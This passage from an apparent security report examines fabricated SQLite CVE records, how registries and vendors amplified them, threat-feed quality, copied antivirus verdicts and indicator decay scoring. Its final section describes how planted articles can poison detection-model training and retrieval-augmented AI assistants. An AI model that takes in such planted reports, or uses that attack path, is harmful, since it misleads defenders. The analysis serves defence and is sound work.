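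The vendor's own site has to confirm the flaw, and a link in the record is not enough. A participant in Hipp's thread wrote that for years MITRE had added vendor links to its records that sometimes led to nonexistent or unrelated sites. The same participant said that MITRE often enters "n/a" for the affected product. Berger lists empty product fields as a warning sign, but if MITRE leaves them empty for real flaws too, they are weak evidence of whether a record is true, and contradictory versions are better evidence.

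A vendor's developers know the code, so their denial deserves weight, but they also have a reason to deny flaws. In this case, outsiders at JFrog and Fedora had independently reached the same conclusion. Voss reports that SQLite's page now describes the six records as unreproducible and apparently AI hallucinations.

A text search would have exposed three of JFrog's six records, because the function or line numbers were missing from the stated release. Comparing two releases would have exposed a fourth, whose supposed fix did not exist. Exposing the other two would have required someone who could read the code. In one, the cited lines exist but contain a comment and a memory allocation, both unrelated to the claim. In the other, the function is real but takes different arguments, and SQLite clears the pointer immediately after freeing the memory.

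A forger who gives a model the correct source files will get real function names and line numbers, so the search will probably expose fewer fakes as forgers take more care. Several participants in the CVE Program's forum had already noticed that obvious junk was disappearing and that even incorrect reports now looked professional.

Reproduction gave weaker evidence than the bare result suggests, because three of the six inputs were malformed. SQLite rejected them before reaching the code in question, so their failure neither confirmed nor refuted the claims, which were settled by reading the code. The other three inputs ran normally. JFrog also ran the advisories through GPTZero, a detector of machine-written text, which marked them as AI-generated, but that doesn't show whether they were true.

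Hipp's quicker rule was to assume that any new CVE against SQLite is fake. That was sound advice for the last week of July, but it is a bad rule to keep following, because people had used AI to find plenty of real bugs in SQLite that spring. According to Voss, version 3.53.4 consisted mostly of fixes for them.

No team can run all five checks on hundreds of new records a day, so it has to start with the records that could affect its own systems. SQLite's developers argue that every past SQLite vulnerability required an attacker who could run arbitrary database commands or supply a crafted database file. A company whose applications allow neither can leave a new SQLite record for later, whether or not the record is accurate.

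Defenders can also rank records by evidence of attacks. EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw, put CVE-2026-51297 at 0.3 per cent on the day MITRE withdrew it, lower than nearly three quarters of records. US federal agencies may have as little as three days to apply fixes for the most dangerous flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Inventing a vulnerability would not be enough to get it listed in KEV. A company that instead opens an urgent ticket for every severity score above 9 would have opened several for SQLite.

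### Why nobody stopped the records

MITRE came first, and people disagree about what it owed its readers. One participant in Hipp's thread compared it to a librarian who catalogues what others report. Another replied that MITRE has several roles and had assigned these CVE numbers itself as an ordinary CNA, so it was responsible for getting the records right. The second view fits the facts better, although the rules ask a CNA only for "reasonable evidence".

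Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, calls this an honour system. He says CNAs that assign numbers for other people's code trust the requester because they lack the funding, or the software and equipment, to check claims. That is a fair defence when the product is an expensive industrial controller, but SQLite's source code is free to download, and searching it would have cast doubt on both claims described above within minutes. MITRE could also have written to the developers during the 50 days between reserving CVE-2026-51297 and publishing it, though the rules didn't require it to.

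The organisations that added scores worked from the description. An analyst can take every input to a CVSS score from the text of an advisory, whether or not the flaw exists. CVE-2026-51302 was scored 9.8 in Berger's table, 10.0 and then 7.6 by Red Hat, and 7.5 in OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws. Such disagreement can't serve as a warning of a false record, because it is normal for real flaws too. The US Commerce Department's inspector general found that NIST's severity scores matched those of independent assessors only 12 per cent of the time, *Policy Pulse* reports.

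NIST's decision in April to enrich fewer records is hard to blame for the affair, because the SQLite records had scores within days, and those scores made them look more credible. The decision still affects the other information a reader might want from the NVD. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263 per cent since 2020. Even at its 2025 pace, NIST could have covered well under half of the records published in 2026. Every record still appears in the database, but those outside the priority groups are labelled "Lowest Priority", and NIST has moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to ask for a particular record to be enriched, and it will do so as resources allow.

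The later organisations relied on the earlier ones. Red Hat's import was automatic. The Dutch advisory listed Red Hat's page as a reference and repeated its score of 10.0. By Wednesday a cautious administrator could have found the flaw at MITRE, the NVD, CISA, Red Hat and a European government agency, and taken this as five confirmations, although all five entries originated from a single GitHub account that was a few days old.

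### Reserved, published, disputed, rejected

A CVE number begins as *reserved*, while the details are private, and becomes *published* when the CNA releases the record. If the supplier or someone else contests a published record and the CNA doesn't withdraw it, the CNA can mark it as *disputed*. The description stays up with a note about the disagreement. A disputed record may well be right, and scanners can keep raising alerts for it. A *rejected* record keeps its number, but the CNA replaces the description with an instruction not to use the record.

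The rejection notice for CVE-2026-51297 gives this reason: "Further investigation showed that it was not a security issue." An honest mistake could have received the same wording. The record's original text and links are gone, so a later reader can't learn from it that somebody invented the flaw or which account posted it.

Copies of a rejected CVE record often keep the withdrawn claims. OSV's entry for CVE-2026-51302, last modified the day after MITRE withdrew the record, still had the original description, a high severity score and version 3.41.0 listed as affected. The Dutch centre, NCSC-NL, struck through every sentence of its advisory but left SQLite marked as "known affected" with a score of 10.0 in the machine-readable version. Software that reads only those fields will still raise a critical alert, although a person who opens the page will see the withdrawal.

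Red Hat handled the correction better. Its security team reports in *CVE-2026-51296* that it analysed the affected versions itself and found Red Hat's products unaffected, that SQLite's developers consider the flaw fictitious, and that the CNA has rejected the record. An organisation that republishes CVE data should therefore check the original record's state daily and update its own product and severity fields when that state changes.

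### More than 100,000 records in a year

The CVE Program published 48,171 records in 2025. In February 2026 FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, forecast about 50,000 for the year, and the researcher Jerry Gamblin later forecast 70,135 (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). By 18 September the total had passed 67,000 and the forecast had risen to 96,000 (Mascellino, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, 2026). By 18 November the total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). The average rose from 132 records a day in 2025 to about 257 a day up to mid-September 2026 and about 540 a day over the following two months.

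Most of this growth is probably real flaws, though nobody seems to have tested a random sample of published records to find out. GitHub was still accepting more than nine in ten CVE requests during the spring surge. Suppliers are also finding and fixing far more flaws in their own products. Microsoft's October release fixed 1,411, according to a report linked by O'Flaherty (2026) in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*. If each had its own record, they would make up about one in twelve of a month's records at the autumn rate. The 54 known fakes are about one in 1,900 of the year's total. That is a minimum, since SQLite has more expert readers than most software and fakes about obscure programs may still be in the catalogue. Any such fakes would mostly be among records from CNAs that did not write the software.

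Some of the growth comes from better record-keeping. Gamblin told the CVE Program's forum that more organisations now act as CNAs and document flaws that once went unrecorded. The total also misses some flaws. In August the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, discussed a CNA that had combined several vulnerabilities in one record to save effort, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

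A real flaw isn't necessarily dangerous. Speakers at the forum agreed that the number of disclosed flaws is growing much faster than the number that attackers use. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 of the year's CVE records to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them.

Any remedy for false CVE records has to account for its effect on true ones. Delaying every record by a week would mostly delay true records, including the few that describe vulnerabilities attackers are about to exploit.

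### Letting the developers decide

A project that becomes a CNA is the first to decide on flaws reported in its own software. An anonymous participant in Hipp's thread said that curl, Rust and the Linux kernel had become CNAs, largely because of junk reports. If SQLite had been a CNA, the requests would have gone to the three people best able to recognise them as false.

Hipp read the guide to becoming a CNA and declined: "Yikes, that's a lot of process". Someone who had worked near a company's CNA team told him that getting certified was a chore but the work afterwards was light. His refusal is still reasonable for a team of three, and many open-source projects are smaller than that. Being a CNA also doesn't settle every dispute, as curl's disagreement with MITRE showed.

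It would be simpler to require CNAs to ask the developers before publishing. The CVE Program has written such a rule, but only for AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can assign numbers to flaws they find in other people's software. An AI company may not assign a number if the supplier is itself a CNA. Otherwise it has to contact the supplier, and can publish after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

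The pilot's other conditions are also stricter than those on MITRE's public form. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, check for duplicates, identify the product by its repository or download, and have a person validate each finding. They should propose a fix where feasible and shouldn't assign a number for a flaw that matters only in an unsupported configuration.

These conditions would have stopped the SQLite batch, but they don't apply to someone who opens a GitHub account and fills in a form. The Board confirmed in August that the pilot changes nothing for existing CNAs, including MITRE. So the strictest rules cover companies with research teams, while an anonymous applicant needs only a good-faith statement. Extending the 72-hour rule to MITRE would make sense. If the developers object and explain why, MITRE could hold the record until the requester answers. If they don't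 reply, MITRE could publish on time, so that developers could not keep a flaw unpublished by ignoring the message.

A fixed deadline also has drawbacks. Daniel Larson of CISA warned the forum that overloaded suppliers may not be able to check findings in time. A three-day window can fall on a holiday weekend, and one sender can submit dozens of claims at once. Limiting how many records one requester can have pending for a single project would help with bulk submissions.

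Rules for AI companies are also worth having because the companies find so many flaws. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings by November through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in widely used software, and had made 7,349 public. A record for each finding would add more than a third to the year's total. Anthropic puts the share of true findings at 94.2 per cent, although VulnCheck questions how that figure treats duplicates and withdrawn findings. If that rate held for all 37,966 findings, about 2,200 would be wrong, some forty times as many as in the SQLite batch. The pilot requires human validation, which is meant to catch such errors before publication. In mid-August the Board set up a small group to look again at scope, duplicates and credit.

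### Checking records at the door, and paying for it

Software can do some of the checking before a CNA publishes. Ayala's team is developing a tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions in a report exist, assesses the report's quality and severity against the project's policy, and writes a summary for a person to confirm. A similar tool on MITRE's public form could have stopped at least three of the six SQLite records that JFrog examined. Such a tool can't inspect software whose source code is private.

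CISA's framework of 22 September defines quality broadly, covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Its possible measures include the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often CNAs correct records after publication, but Mascellino notes that it sets no targets or deadlines. The first measure could reward a well-written fake. JFrog's table shows that CVE-2026-51302 had a specific product version attached, so it might have passed a test for complete fields. The second could reward a CNA for ignoring complaints, because a false record counts only once the CNA corrects it. A better measure would be the share of a random sample of records that outside engineers can confirm.

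In September 2025, CISA promised to expand the arrangement that lets it and others add data to published CVE records. More contributors would fill in more of the product names that scanners need, but they would also add scores to more false records unless someone checked the claims first.

Others want to change who runs the system. O'Flaherty recalls that the CVE Program nearly lost its US government funding in 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a global catalogue with more inclusive and transparent governance, to which other countries would contribute money and staff. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek answered NIST's August request for ideas by proposing four structural changes to the whole CVE system. They argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing current vulnerability management.

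Joint funding would make the catalogue less dependent on one government's budget, but it would reduce false records only if some of the money paid people to check claims. That may cost less than it sounds. If a tenth of the year's 100,000 records came from CNAs that did not write the software, and an engineer needed two hours to check each one, the checks would cost $1.2 million a year at sixty dollars an hour. Both assumptions are guesses. The engineer's time is the whole cost for open-source software, but flaws in hardware or expensive commercial products would cost far more to check.

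## Scoring, combining and retiring shared indicators

An indicator is even harder to check than a CVE record. A CVE record names a program that somebody can test, but an indicator may be a single internet address that the attacker may have stopped using by the time anyone looks. Companies that subscribe to feeds with thousands of new entries a day can't investigate every entry, so they have to judge the feed as a whole, limit what any single entry can trigger, and drop stale entries.

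### Six measures of a feed

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) proposed six measures and applied them to 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, collected hourly from December 2017 to July 2018. The sources included public lists, commercial services and an exchange run by Facebook. The researchers sorted the address feeds by what the entries were supposed to be, such as computers that scan the internet for weaknesses, guess passwords or send spam.

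| Measure | What it means | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Number of entries over a period | From 1,572 to 425,967 among feeds of scanners |
| Overlap | Share of one feed's entries that a second feed also lists | Under 1% for most pairs in four of six categories |
| Exclusive share | Share of entries that no other feed lists | 73% for scanners, 88% for password guessers, over 97% elsewhere |
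| Delay | Time between an entry's first appearance in any feed and its appearance in this one | No feed consistently ahead of the others |
| Accuracy | Share of entries that belong in the feed | Only an upper limit |
| Coverage | Share of the real threats that the feed lists | Under 2% of scanners, for all the feeds together |

Nobody has a complete list of hostile addresses to compare a feed with, so the researchers counted entries that were almost certainly wrong. Of the 47 address feeds, 33 listed at least one address that no network was using, and 21 listed an address belonging to a popular website, such as GitHub, Dropbox or Bing. Twelve listed reserved addresses, which should never appear on the public internet. These counts set only a maximum for accuracy, because a feed could also list thousands of innocent home computers without failing any of the tests.

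An entry that looks wrong may be deliberate. In one paid spam feed, 79 per cent of the addresses were unreachable. Researchers who studied the feed think the provider probably included them on purpose, because some spam lists cover address ranges that criminals own but aren't using. Subscribers need to know what an entry means before they can judge whether it is right.

The coverage test used a network of more than 16 million mostly idle addresses. Ordinary users have no reason to contact these, so a computer that contacts many of them within minutes is almost certainly scanning. The network recorded 20.7 million scanners in three months. Together, the scanner feeds listed only 1.7 per cent of them, and about 10 per cent of those that had probed more than 10,000 addresses. But the feeds' entries were mostly accurate, since 85 per cent of the addresses matched a scanner that the network had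 recorded.

Someone who invents entries can score very well on four of these measures. Invented addresses add volume, overlap with nothing, count as exclusive and have no delay, since no other feed listed them first. Only accuracy and coverage would expose the fraud, and checking either requires outside evidence. A buyer who compares feeds by size and novelty is using the measures that text generators have made easiest to fake.

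*TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that gathers indicators from social media. A 31-day comparison with public threat feeds found few matches in some of them, including nine in MalwareBazaar, which collects malware samples, and three in URLhaus, which lists web addresses that spread malware. An indicator missing from such feeds could be an early warning or a mistake, and its absence doesn't show which. As further evidence, the paper reports how many antivirus engines had flagged the indicators, but this helps only if the engines' verdicts are independent.

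### Paid feeds and newer measurements

Expensive feeds overlap just as little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors through an organisation that subscribed to both. Such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attacker groups, but on average only 2.5 per cent of the file hashes, 2.8 per cent of the addresses and 4.0 per cent of the domains for those groups appeared in both feeds. When both listed an indicator, one vendor listed it about a month after the other, though this figure is based on only 44 indicators.

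Low overlap between paid feeds seems to mean that a second feed adds coverage, though *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) takes it as a sign that paid feeds add little. If both feeds are accurate, a second feed that shares 4 per cent of its entries with the first is almost entirely new information. The low overlap also suggests that neither vendor sees much of what a group does. Over five months of 2018, the larger feed listed 13 per cent of the indicators in the smaller one, and the smaller listed 1.3 per cent of those in the larger. If the two vendors worked independently and their entries were right, the larger feed's vendor was finding roughly 13 per cent of what there was to find and the other roughly 1 per cent.

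The 14 customers whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed didn't much mind poor coverage and preferred small, selective feeds that wasted little of their analysts' time. The head of security operations at an internet provider said one paid source had negative value, because investigating its false alarms took more time than the source was worth. Choosing feeds this way is sensible, especially during a flood of entries. But customers who called paid feeds "accurate" often meant that they were short, and a short list contains fewer false entries even if the same share of it is wrong.

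For *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent harmless but suspicious-looking test files to 30 security vendors. Each file contacted a unique domain name when run, so the researchers could see who had run it and who had passed it on. About two-thirds of the vendors analysed the files, but only 17 per cent shared what they found, and some took days to do so. Low overlap between feeds may therefore be partly due to vendors not sharing their findings. Four hubs handled much of the redistribution, so one hub's mistake can reach many feeds.

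### When agreement is only copying

An address listed by two feeds is safer to block than one listed by a single feed only if each feed found the address for itself. Suppose each feed wrongly lists 10 per cent of the harmless addresses it considers. If the feeds work independently, both will list a given harmless address 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If both copy a third source that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, both will list it 10 per cent of the time.

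The table applies this to 1,000 suspicious addresses, of which 100 are hostile. Each feed lists 60 per cent of the hostile ones.

| | One feed | Two independent feeds agree | Two copies of one source agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile addresses listed | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| Harmless addresses listed | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| Hostile share of the list | 40% | 80% | 40% |

Adding more copies would change nothing. Partial copying does nearly as much damage. If the second feed copies the first for half of the addresses and checks the other half itself, a harmless address will appear in both feeds 5.5 per cent of the time.

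In 2010 the Russian company Kaspersky Lab tested how far antivirus vendors copy one another's verdicts. According to its blog, Securelist, it created 20 harmless files, deliberately marked ten of them as malicious in its own product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a service that shows how dozens of antivirus engines judge a file. Ten days later, as many as 14 other vendors were flagging files from the marked set. The rival company ESET objected, in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), that several of those vendors had flagged only one or two. Even so, an analyst who checked one of the worst-affected files would have seen many vendors call it malicious, possibly all because of Kaspersky's false verdict.

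Boris Sharov, who ran another Russian antivirus company, Dr.Web, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). His company sent two slightly altered clean files to a testing laboratory and said that they were clean. Seven products flagged them. A week later half of all products did, although Dr.Web never had.

Vendors can have good reason to copy each other's verdicts. A reader of that article pointed out that they faced more than 100,000 new samples a day, too many for any one company to analyse, so it made sense to divide the work. The flood of machine-generated content strengthens this argument. But companies that divide the work lose the second opinion, so they shouldn't count each other's verdicts as confirmation.

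Engines can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Galloway and colleagues wrapped WinRAR, an ordinary file-compression program, in the kind of encryption malware often uses. Between 31 and 40 of VirusTotal's 72 engines flagged it, probably because many of them reacted to the wrapper. Language models can also fail in the same way. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from three companies could identify attack techniques from records of malware running. All three missed every one of the 21 cases in which the malware had disguised itself as something legitimate. Two feeds that use different models may therefore still make the same mistakes.

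A subscriber can look for copying by comparing its own feeds. Bouwman and colleagues compared some open lists, chosen because other lists often reused them. One contained 83 per cent of the entries in a second list, which contained 78 per cent of the entries in the first. It would be prudent to count such a pair as one source. Telling which list copied the other is harder. Li and colleagues found that 93 per cent of one list of password guessers also appeared in a larger list, which had published 88 per cent of the shared entries first. The smaller list may have copied the larger one, but both could have recorded the same attacks. It helps to ask each provider which entries come from its own sensors.

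Requiring two feeds to agree before acting would be a mistake even if every feed were independent. In most of the categories that Li and colleagues studied, more than 97 per cent of entries appeared in only one feed, so the rule would discard nearly everything. An independent second report is a good reason to raise an entry's score, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the entry is wrong.

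### How good machine-made indicators are

Vasan and colleagues also tested how well models extract indicators. They gave three models the records of 45 malware samples run in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs what a program does. Two analysts had labelled 1,472 indicators in the records, which the models had to pick out from the traces of normal computer activity.

| Method | Share of its entries that were right | Share of the real indicators it found |
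|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: list everything recorded | 9% | 100% |
| Fixed rule: list what the malware created or changed | 41% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2 | 51% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 25% |

Using a model would make a feed shorter and much cleaner if the producer had been publishing the output of a fixed rule, but if the model replaced a careful analyst, more than one entry in five could be wrong even with the best of the three models. Newer models may do better, and the researchers expect splitting the work into smaller steps to improve results.

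The researchers also gave the same models finished findings about several intrusions and had them convert the findings into STIX files. Every file was valid, so receiving software would have accepted it, but GLM 5.2's files contained 73 links between items, and only 38 were correct. A wrong link might tie a harmless file's hash to malware, and checking the format would not reveal the error.

None of these studies establishes that machine-made indicators have degraded the feeds companies use today. The data that Li, Bouwman and their colleagues analysed end in 2018, before language models could do this work. Galloway and colleagues tracked test files, and Vasan and colleagues worked with evidence they had prepared. Of the 18 producers of shared intelligence Vasan and colleagues surveyed, only 3 used language models. To show that live feeds have got worse, someone would have to check random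 samples of entries from the same feeds before and after their producers adopted models. The case for precautions rests on laboratory error rates and on how little effort it now takes to produce entries.

### What a false entry does when blocking is automatic

In April 2010 a major antivirus vendor released an update that mistakenly marked svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as malicious. Computers running Windows XP restarted repeatedly, according to AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on security*. The vendor quickly replaced the update, but a machine that keeps restarting may be hard to repair remotely.

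Li and colleagues found false entries that would have caused less dramatic problems. A company that loaded the feed containing GitHub's address straight into its firewall could have cut its programmers off from their code. One paid malware feed listed 3,489 addresses belonging to content delivery networks, which serve many websites from the same machines, so blocking one address blocks all the sites that share it.

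A false entry can also hurt the owner of a domain. Galloway and colleagues traced one of their test files from a single vendor through several others. On the tenth day, the file's domain appeared on a blocklist. A day later the registrar, the company that had registered the domain for the researchers, suspended it, citing the blocklist. The decision was understandable because the researchers had built the file to look suspicious, but the domain had never harmed anyone.

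Some false entries may be sabotage. In August 2015 Reuters quoted unnamed former employees of Kaspersky Lab who said the company had tricked rivals into flagging good files. Eugene Kaspersky, its chief executive, denied it, as KrebsOnSecurity recounts. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false detections at several companies. The public record doesn't establish who was responsible. Either way, a shared service can carry a false verdict into products whose makers never examined the file.

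Email administrators have faced this problem since 1997, when the internet engineer Paul Vixie started the Real-time Blackhole List of addresses that sent or supported spam. Mail servers could check each sender against the list and refuse messages from listed addresses. Many similar lists followed, but their coverage was patchy. One study cited by Li and colleagues found that spam blocklists missed 35 per cent of the addresses that had sent spam to two traps. A wrong entry could also stop a company's mail to every organisation that used the list.

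A whole list can also go wrong. The Open Relay Database closed in December 2006, but many mail servers kept querying it. In March 2008 it began returning every address as listed, and the servers that still relied on it rejected all their incoming mail. An abandoned feed can likewise make a firewall block all incoming traffic, so subscribers should disconnect feeds that have closed and set their software to ignore any source that suddenly lists far more entries than usual.

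Blocklists developed several ways to correct mistakes. Spamhaus, the best-known operator, handles removals from its main list with the network that owns the address instead of the individual customer. The Composite Blocking List let anyone remove an address through a web form, but listed it again if its sensors detected more spam. Others let entries expire after a period without new spam, and some charged for faster removal, which angered people whose addresses had been listed by mistake.

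Removal with automatic relisting copes best with a flood. The operator doesn't have to judge whether a removal request is honest, so it doesn't matter if a model wrote ten thousand of them. If a spammer gets an address removed, the address is relisted when its next message reaches a sensor. This works because the operator can see the bad behaviour for itself. An ISAC that passes on a member's claim about an address has no such sensor, so a person has to read the evidence when the owner objects.

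### Checking entries on arrival

Subscribers can prevent most of this damage by putting a few steps between the feed and the firewall. The first step is to compare each new entry with a list of services known to be harmless. MISP comes with "warning lists" of public name servers, popular websites and the address ranges of large cloud companies. A company should add its own addresses, its suppliers' addresses and those of its software update servers. This would stop the simplest attempts to make it block itself. The check takes little computing, since the list that Li and colleagues built from about 12,000 popular websites had only 42,436 addresses.

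A match isn't a reason to discard the entry. Criminals do put malicious files on GitHub and Dropbox, so the report behind the entry may be accurate. The remedy is to block something narrower, such as the file's exact web address or hash, and leave the rest of the service open.

Entries that pass go into quarantine, where software searches the company's recent logs for them. If nobody has contacted an address in the past 90 days, the software can block it at once, because blocking it will probably not disrupt anyone even if the entry is false. If 400 employees contact it every working day, the entry is either a mistake or evidence of a serious infection, and an analyst should investigate before the software blocks it. In the meantime, the system raises an alert when a computer contacts the address but lets the connection through.

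Alerting before blocking delays protection, and some indicators don't last long. Most of the servers that attackers use to control infected machines last five days or less, according to Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time*, and domains that malware generates by formula typically last 24 hours. A fixed two-day trial for every entry would take up much of a server's life and outlast a typical generated domain. Sorting entries by past traffic avoids most of that delay because few entries will match that traffic.

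The review work still grows with volume. If one entry in 500 matches recent traffic, a day with 10,000 new entries leaves 20 for an analyst, a little over three hours' work at ten minutes each. A day with 100,000 leaves 200, or 33 hours. Subscribers therefore need to limit how many new entries they accept from each feed and hold the rest. The limit should be based on the feed's volume in recent weeks, because normal volumes change widely. Li and colleagues found that one feed's daily additions had grown almost a hundredfold in two years, while another's had fallen by 99 per cent.

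Entries that need a decision also need a rating. Intelligence services rate the source and the information separately, in a scheme often called the Admiralty Code. A letter from A to E rates how reliable the source has been, and F means its reliability is unknown. A number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) rates how likely the claim is to be true, and 6 means nobody can judge it. The table gives one way to act on the ratings.

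| Rating | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | A usually reliable partner reports an address, and another company saw the same attack in its own logs | Block |
| B4 | The same partner reports an address that belongs to a large cloud company | Alert only, and ask the partner |
| F2 | An unknown account reports an address with log extracts that fit a known attack | Alert, and block if local logs agree |
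| F6 | An unknown account reports an address and nothing else | Hold |

The separate ratings stop a source's good reputation from making a doubtful claim look credible, and they let a newcomer's strong evidence count. They also matter when attackers take over a trusted member's account. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018) mention this case in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* and suggest temporarily adjusting the trust in that organisation. A rating of "1" should require a separate observation.

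STIX lets senders rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The rating is useful when the receiver knows the sender and how strictly that sender uses the scale. A model can fill in "95" as easily as "50", so a rating from an unknown source should carry no weight.

Subscribers can correct one another after an entry has spread. In MISP, members can report a *sighting*, meaning they have observed the indicator themselves, or mark it as a false positive. Few members do either. In January 2018 the main private-sector community run by CIRCL held 1,048,405 items but had recorded only 10,219 sightings, including 30 confirmed false positives, according to Iklody and colleagues. The number of false entries could be higher, because nobody had reported anything about most items. By 2024 the community held more than 7.3 million items, according to MISP's training notes (2024). Unless reports grew as fast,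 each entry now gets less scrutiny, and a lack of complaints is weaker evidence that an entry is correct than it was in 2018.

### Taking entries out again

A correct indicator can become false, for example when the owner of a hacked web server cleans it up or an internet provider gives the attacker's old address to a new customer. If nobody removes the entry, subscribers keep blocking someone who has done nothing wrong.

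In STIX, only the creator of an object can revoke it, by issuing a final version marked as no longer valid. After that, the creator can't issue further versions under the same identifier. An indicator can also have an end date from the start. Revocation works well between organisations that know each other, as long as the receiving software stores the identifier with every firewall rule it creates. Otherwise the rule stays in place after the indicator is revoked, much as copies of the SQLite records kept their severity scores after MITRE had rejected the originals. If a disposable account created the indicator, nobody will revoke it, so subscribers need their own expiry rule.

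Feeds handle expiry very differently. In the study by Li and colleagues, one list of malware servers kept nearly all its entries for the whole period of almost eight months, while another on a similar subject dropped more than 70 per cent of its entries within six days. Many feeds only announce new entries and leave subscribers to decide when to delete them. In three malware feeds, more than 40 per cent of the entries had also been in the same feed two years earlier, so a short expiry for every indicator would remove servers that were apparently still in use.

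MISP's answer is a score that falls with time. Iklody and colleagues give each entry a base score between 0 and 100, made from the labels that people have attached to it and the receiver's confidence in the source. For example, if both count equally, a label of "usually confident" is worth 0.75 and the source has a confidence of 0.85, the base score is 50 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.85 = 80. The score after a time *t* is then

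*score* = *base score* × (1 − (*t* / *τ*)^(1/*δ*)),

where *τ* is the lifetime, after which the score reaches zero, and *δ* is the speed of decay. If *δ* is 1, the score falls in a straight line. If it is larger, most of the loss comes early, and if it is smaller, most of it comes late.

The paper's first example is the address of a hacked web server, with a base score of 80 and a lifetime of seven days, the time an internet provider might allow its customer to clean up. The score is meant to halve in two days, and the paper sets the decay speed *δ* to 0.55. But two days is 2/7 of the lifetime, and 2/7 raised to the power 1/0.55 is about 0.10, which leaves a score of 72. To reach 40 after two days, *δ* has to be about 1.81, or roughly 1/0.55. The paper appears to give the value of the exponent, 1/*δ*, as the value of *δ*.

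| Age in days | Score with *δ* = 0.55, as printed | Score with *δ* = 1.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 78 | 53 |
| 2 | 72 | 40 |
| 4 | 51 | 21 |
| 6 | 20 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

If a company stops blocking an address when its score falls below 30, it would block the address for 5.4 days with the printed setting but only 3 days with the corrected one. The paper's second example, a file hash with a 60-day lifetime and a *δ* of 0.3, works as described and loses half its score after about 48 days. Anyone who sets up a decay model should calculate a few scores by hand before relying on it.

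Lifetimes vary widely in practice. Netresec suggests keeping an address for about two weeks after the last sighting, and a domain perhaps a little longer. ELLIO's *MISP Decay Model* recommends a lifetime of 90 days, a *δ* of 0.4 and a cut-off score of 30 for the company's own scanner data. An entry with a base score of 80 would stay active for 75 days on those settings. The longer period may suit alerts on scanning, but a firewall that used it would probably keep blocking many addresses long after the attacker had left.

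One refinement sets an indicator's lifetime according to the attacker group behind it. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a study that measured how long different groups kept their domains in use. For an 18-day-old domain linked to the group APT29, the usual formula gave a score of 64 and the adjusted one gave 3.25, so with a cut-off of 30 only the usual formula would keep the domain. If a report names the wrong group, the indicator will also get the wrong lifetime. The study left out IP addresses because they changed hands too quickly to give a useful signal.

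MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019) explains that each new sighting resets an indicator's score to its base value and restarts the decay. That makes sense when an analyst has seen the attacker return, but detection systems can also report sightings automatically whenever traffic matches an entry. If someone listed a popular website by mistake, every ordinary visit would count as a sighting, and the false entry would never expire. Feeds that repeat themselves could have the same effect. Li and colleagues found one that republished all its old entries at the end of every month. Only a sighting that comes with evidence of hostile behaviour, such as a password-guessing attempt or a malicious download, should reset the score.

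## Protecting detection models and AI assistants from planted reports

Much of what defenders know about attackers comes as prose, in blog posts, company reports, forum threads and social media. Few security teams can read it all, so they use software to process it, and some of that software is also trained on it. A planted article can therefore do harm even if no analyst reads it.

### From a blog post to an alert

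In the typical pipeline that Shafee and colleagues assembled from earlier systems, a program first collects text from public sources. A model called a relevance classifier discards texts it judges unrelated to security. An extraction model then picks out names and relationships, such as which group used which malware. Some systems store these in a *knowledge graph*, a database of things and the links between them.

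A detection model may later train on the collected material. An AI assistant may search the material whenever an analyst asks a question and pass the best matches to a language model, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG).

| Stage | What the software does | What a planted text can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copies posts and reports | Get in, because anyone can publish |
| Relevance | Discards text that is not about security | Pass as security news |
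| Extraction | Stores names and links | Add a false link |
| Training | Adjusts a detection model to fit the examples | Shift what the model flags |
| Retrieval | Gives an assistant the best matches | Become the assistant's only evidence |

The attacker only has to reach the first stage. According to the review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), publishing a text is enough, without breaking into the database.

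False links also appear in knowledge graphs when nobody has planted a report. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) explains that a report about one intrusion often mentions other groups that have used the same methods, and language models confuse those groups with the one responsible. An error in a knowledge graph is therefore weak evidence of sabotage.

### Fake reports and expert readers

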